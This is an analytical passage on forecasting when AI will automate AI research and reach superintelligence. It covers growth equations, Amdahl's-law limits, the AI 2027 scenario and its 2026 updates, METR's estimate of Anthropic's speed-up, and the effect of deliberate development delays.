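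Training data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 there will be too little text on the internet to sustain even the current rate of progress. Models can generate their own training material in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. In a field such as biology, new data may have to come from slow and expensive experiments.

### Extrapolating far beyond the data

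The growth equation assumes that every doubling of research input brings the same number of doublings in efficiency. Eth and Davidson justify this partly by analogy with manufacturing, where costs often fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For transistors and solar panels, this has held over several orders of magnitude. But factories also learn from making more of the same product, which isn't the same as research. Eth and Davidson list the equation's assumption among those most likely to overturn their analysis.

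Full automation would also take the equation far outside the range in which anyone has tested it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens (pieces of text) a day. An AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task with an eight-hour limit. If it did as much as an expert does in that time, the computers could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Economists have mostly tested these equations on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year.

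Crowding is one possible source of error. At *λ* = 0.6, a thousandfold increase in research effort makes progress 63 times as fast, but at *λ* = 0.4 only 16 times as fast. No laboratory has increased its research effort that much in a short time, so the historical data can't show which value would apply, or whether *λ* would stay constant.

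## Running a forecast with and without the human limit

To put a date on a milestone, a forecaster needs to know how long it would take at the old pace of progress, what the current pace is, how fast that pace is growing, and what might stop the growth, such as the human limit.

### A worked timeline

Suppose a milestone is six years away at the old pace, and the pace has just doubled.

| What happens to the pace | Years until the milestone |
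|---|---|
| It returns to the old level | 6 |
| It stays at twice the old level | 3 |
| It starts at twice the old level, doubles every year and stops at 3 times | 2.1 |
| It starts at twice the old level and doubles every year without stopping | 1.6 |

The first two results are simple division. In the last row, the progress made after *t* years, counted in years at the old pace, is

2 × (2^*t* − 1) / ln 2.

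This reaches 6 when *t* is 1.6, and by then the pace is about six times the old one. In the third row, the pace reaches its ceiling after 0.6 years, when 1.4 years' worth of progress is complete. The remaining 4.6 years' worth takes 1.5 years at three times the old pace.

The ceiling of 3 represents the human limit. Under Amdahl's law, it applies if people still do a third of the work and AI can't make that third any faster. Removing the limit saves only about six months here, because most of the speed-up comes before the limit matters much, but it saves more time on more distant milestones. A milestone 30 years away at the old pace would take 10.1 years with the limit and 3.5 without it. The limit therefore matters much more for forecasts of superintelligence than for forecasts of the next few steps in automating research.

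### Forecasts that keep people in the research

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, once the most influential forecast of this kind, did not account for AI speeding up research. It estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, partly by comparison with the human brain. It then projected when falling chip prices, rising budgets and better software would make that training run affordable, with a median date of around 2050. It assumed that better software would halve the required compute every two to three years, an improvement of about 1.3× a year, however capable AI became. It did not model human effort separately, because this fixed trend already assumed that researchers would keep improving software at their past rate.

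Thomas Kwa's model of February 2026 does include the feedback, but people never leave the research entirely. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes it with this equation:

*S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

Here *S* is software efficiency, *S*′ is how fast it rises, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. AI does its tasks instantly and people do only the rest, so at 90% automation each researcher counts as ten. The exponents *α* and *ζ* are the returns to labour and compute, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

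The share of automated tasks follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. The ratio of automated to remaining tasks rises with effective compute raised to the power *v*. Going from 50% to 99% automation raises that ratio from 1 to 99, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/*v*). Kwa put 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2. At the model's starting rates, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year (2.6× from compute and 5× from software). If it continued at that rate, the step from 50% to 99% would take:

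| 1/*v* | Growth in effective compute needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 985× | 2.7 |
| 3 | 970,000× | 5.4 |
| 4.2 | 240 million× | 7.5 |

Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could do between a quarter and half of the tasks, and that growth in compute and staff would slow after 2029. The median run passes 99% automation in late 2032. In most runs, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035.

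The human limit slows progress only a little in this model, because labour has only 12–35% of the weight in research. At 99% automation each researcher does the work of 100, but with a labour exponent of 0.2 this multiplies research output by only 100^0.2 ≈ 2.5. Most of the remaining increase comes from growth in compute. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact date, and describes most of the inputs as educated guesses.

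### AI 2027's speed-up multipliers

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a forecast of much faster progress. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, though its median dates were somewhat later.

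For the calculation behind the scenario, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines four milestones. It estimates how long people alone would need to get from each one to the next, with no growth in training compute, and how much faster AI would make software progress at each stage.

| Milestone | Speed-up of software progress | Years people alone would need to reach the next one | Median date |
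|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5× | 4 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25× | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250× | 95 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000× | – | April 2028 |

The superhuman coder matches a company's best engineer, works 30 times as fast and runs as 30 copies for each of the company's researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that writing code would become about 100 times faster, but that waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 5.

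The multiplier rises on the way to the next milestone. If it rises by the same percentage with each year's worth of progress, the first step takes

4 / (5 × ln 5) × (1 − 1/5) ≈ 0.4 years.

The published median is slightly shorter, at 0.3 years, because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher.

The middle estimates for all three steps add up to 118 years of human work, which the forecast expects to be done in about 13 months. If people stayed in charge of the research and the speed-up remained at 5, the same work would take about 24 years. Nearly all of the difference comes from the later multipliers, which nobody can measure yet. The forecast is therefore very uncertain, and its 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

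### What forecasters expected in 2025

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median answer was 20% among 8 people with experience of AI research or forecasting, and 8% among 10 "superforecasters" with excellent records in general forecasting.

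Participants then answered again on the assumption that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' stayed almost the same, at 20.5%. The experts gave the acceleration a better than even chance only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and even then some superforecasters doubted the acceleration would happen.

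The sample was tiny, and participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. There is also some reason to discount the lower figure. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

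### The AI Futures Project's revisions up to August 2026

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model had. A major reason was that the new model assumed smaller gains from AI before coding was fully automated. The group has since moved its forecast to earlier dates.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the takeoff from the automation of coding to superintelligence fills 2027, 21 to 33 months after the scenario was published. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the 65% to about 75%.

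In April, the dates began to move earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo now thought that METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough that he now thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of 1 year instead of 3.

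Time horizons had proved an awkward basis for the model because nobody knew what horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether horizons would grow faster and faster. Kwa found that changing only the assumption about growth could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two alternatives in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred the one based on engineers' speedup, and the forecast dates changed only slightly.

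### The update of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic substantially changed the forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This fits METR's central guesses that progress was twice the old pace with AI and would have been 1.2 times the old pace without it, since 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7. The low and high ends of METR's range give 1.2 and 2.1.

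Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had a probability of less than 4%. The speed-up is also about five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

Lifland and colleagues then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone in several ways. They now define it as the point when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human researchers.

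| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
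| Tom Davidson's simple model of the software feedback | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Research taste has two dates because one calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs and the other does not. For uplift per index point, the later date assumes that staff reports are accurate, while the earlier date assumes that AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. Davidson's model applies only if software progress can keep accelerating without new hardware.

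At least three of these methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, and two of those still give dates in 2027. The early dates therefore depend more on the recent pace continuing than on the feedback described in the previous section. However, the methods are not independent evidence, because several rely on data from Anthropic and some use the same self-reports.

The date from extending labour uplift also depends on how much uplift the milestone requires. As a rough illustration, the average uplift in Anthropic's staff polls was 4 in March 2026 and 12 in October. An AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1, so the part due to AI rose from 3 to 11, doubling every 3.7 months. At that rate, uplift would reach 100 in about October 2027 and 1,000 a year later. Two polls are too few to establish a trend, and nobody knows whether 100 or 1,000 is closer to the uplift the milestone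 requires.

In the sixth method, Lifland and colleagues run the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and keep only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by about as much as METR's figures imply. These runs fall within a small part of the range the forecasters had thought plausible, so they may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. In a typical one, AI's research taste already equalled a median researcher's in September 2026. TasteVal supports this for set tasks with a clear score, but METR's tests of judgement do not. When the runs also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because such runs show slower growth.

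The update gives a unanimous forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

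Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the earlier model had been so wrong. They considered changes to its inputs and to the model itself, and called the analysis highly preliminary. One leading candidate is that the model underestimated the gains from AI that is close to the Automated Coder milestone but hasn't reached it. That would fit the model's history, since the December 2025 version had moved the dates back partly by assuming smaller gains at this stage. The model may also have been roughly right, and METR's estimate of the speed-up too high.

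### Amdahl's law and the largest multipliers

Critics of *AI 2027* have used Amdahl's law to argue that 250-fold or 2,000-fold speed-ups are impossible. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is no help with the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can become at most 100 times as fast. Being extremely good at other activities, such as choosing experiments, could only partly make up for this.

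The usual reply is that the argument applies only to AI that hasn't yet reached the milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher 30 times as fast, so it must be useful in every activity the job involves. If it does the 10 hardest activities only as well as people but 30 times as fast, the ceiling rises from 100 to 3,000.

This answers the objection to the multipliers but moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. If a few activities are hard to automate, the superhuman researcher will arrive later than forecast, and the estimate of four years of human work between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher is too low. Building better models may also involve far more than research and coding, such as collecting data in other fields. Amdahl's law therefore casts more doubt on the date of full automation than on the speed of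 progress afterwards, though experiment compute could still limit that speed.

### Slower growth in compute

People are not the only limit that could bind before 2030. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, considered what would happen if AI companies could no longer increase their compute as quickly. In their model, better algorithms come only from experiment compute, so neither human nor AI labour limits progress. After a short adjustment, this gives

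growth of time horizons = *c* × growth of research and training compute,

where *c* is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast, and a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14.

They applied this to OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The forecast date for AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability then moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is 7 years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows.

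As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, as the researchers' model requires, though the gains levelled off slightly for the largest language models. This supports the link between compute and time horizons, but doesn't test whether AI labour can speed up the search for better algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that their model assumes it can't.

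METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration fits poorly with this model. It would fit better if experiment compute had grown unusually fast. Either way, a slowdown from 2028 would come too late to affect a milestone that arrives in 2027. The slowdown would matter much more if the AI Futures Project's dates were a few years too early.

### The case against expecting superintelligence in 2027

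The November forecasts depend heavily on METR's assessment, but the published version omits its most informative evidence. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 on the update, notes that the missing parts include the details behind METR's conclusion about training compute.

Tadepalli (2026), who had earlier largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that growth in experiment compute deserves more weight as a rival explanation for the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not experiment compute. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, a model by Ryan Greenblatt suggests that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI's help. Dividing METR's 1.9 by 1.24 would leave a factor of about 1.5 for everything else.

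Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more compute. AI would then have indirectly caused some of the extra compute. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because a company can't keep its experiment compute growing above trend indefinitely.

The large uplifts that Anthropic's staff report also have implausible consequences. Tadepalli calculates that, in Greenblatt's model, a company whose AI made every researcher 7 times as fast would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up the AI. These figures imply that the value of a team grows with roughly the square root of its size, so making each person 7 times as fast is worth about as much as 50 times as many people. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept this trade.

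OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the company's best AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that corresponds to a speed-up of 1 / √0.6 ≈ 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. This result is a reason to distrust the poll average of 12, but it doesn't show that the true uplift at Anthropic is 1.3, because it comes from a different company and leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

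Finally, Tadepalli cites Google DeepMind's return to the front with its Gemini 4 models. If AI assistance now decided who leads, a company with weaker internal models should not have been able to catch up. Tadepalli concedes that Google DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

Even a correct forecast for AI research would not settle when AI will surpass experts in other fields. That may require data that only real-world use can provide, and METR's assessment does not cover those fields. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's model to explore a related problem within research, how to tell whether a better score means a better model. In the original model, AI's skill at every kind of research judgement improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If the skill of judging real value improves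 by only 0.5 standard deviations, TED-AI arrives in February 2029. The 20-month difference comes from changing how fast this one skill improves, and nobody has measured either rate.

Naam instead criticises the forecasts by comparing where they said AI would be by now with where it is. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. The tasks differ too much for these ratios to measure how far behind progress is, but the ratios make it hard to accept both the scenario's task lengths and the claim that research is ahead of schedule.

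Zvi Mowshowitz, who accepts most of METR's findings, takes a middle position. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

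### How much a deliberate delay changes the date

Forecasting models can also estimate the effect of a company choosing to slow down. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Research continues during the delay, so the company can start training with better methods. Lifland thinks the true figure would be slightly higher.

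Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day version. A waiting period has a larger effect because it interrupts the feedback itself:

| Measure | Delay to the Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

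Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found similar delays to superintelligence of 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. During the wait, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the same takeoff model as Lifland, so their result checks the calculation but not the takeoff model's assumptions.

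These delays would be different in a model where progress comes mainly from large training runs. There, a six-week delay to one run could delay progress by close to six weeks.

### Checking a forecast

The worked timeline shows which inputs are worth varying. The original example started at twice the old pace, with the pace doubling every year and a milestone six years away:

| Change to the example | Years with a ceiling of 3 | Years without a ceiling |
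|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| The pace starts at 1.3 times the old one | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| The pace doubles every two years | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| The milestone is 12 years away | 4.1 | 2.4 |

The distance to the milestone matters most when the forecast includes a ceiling. Without a ceiling, an error in the distance matters far less, and the starting pace and its growth matter about as much as the distance does. A forecaster should therefore run both versions with several distances, then vary the inputs that determine the ceiling, above all the elasticity of substitution and the growth of experiment compute. In Kwa's model, *β* and 1/*v* had the largest effect, and both would have to be near the slow end of their ranges to push 99% automation past 2036.

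The models are hard to test against the past because, as Kwa points out, AI did too little research before 2025 for older data to be informative. Forecasters have to commit to predictions and wait, and the predictions need to cover intermediate steps. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* works out which intermediate steps would have to happen for Anthropic's forecast to be likely.

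An overall grade can hide the most important error. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, they put overall progress at 65% of the predicted pace, but AI's measured contribution to research was only 17% of the scenario's figure. Nine months later, the group judged that contribution to be five months ahead of the scenario.

A capability index gives an early test of whether the acceleration is real, but only a late test of the human limit. If the old pace was 15 points a year, the four cases in the original timeline would bring these gains:

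| Points gained after | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old pace | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Steady at twice the old pace | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Doubling every year, stopping at 3 times | 18 | 40 | 63 |
| Doubling every year without stopping | 18 | 43 | 79 |

The error on a single model's score is about 4 points. By May 2027, several new models could show whether Anthropic has returned to its old pace. A return to that pace would count strongly against the November forecasts. The last two rows are still too close to tell apart after a year. The difference is clear after 18 months, but by then the version without a limit is only about a month from the milestone.

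Earlier evidence on the human limit has to come from the research work itself. If AI's designs for new evaluations remain useless to METR's staff through 2027, or agents still can't turn a known idea into a working training method, people probably remain the bottleneck. Figures showing that Anthropic's experiment compute grew much faster than trend in 2026 would weaken the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration. It would count against the slower forecasts if a company automated 99% of its research well before 2030, or if an agent invented a training technique as good as a leading one invented by people.

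A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would, by definition, rather lose its best human researchers than its AI. So if the leading companies are still competing for human researchers at the end of 2027, and no deliberate slowdown has taken place, the AI Futures Project's forecast will almost certainly have been wrong.
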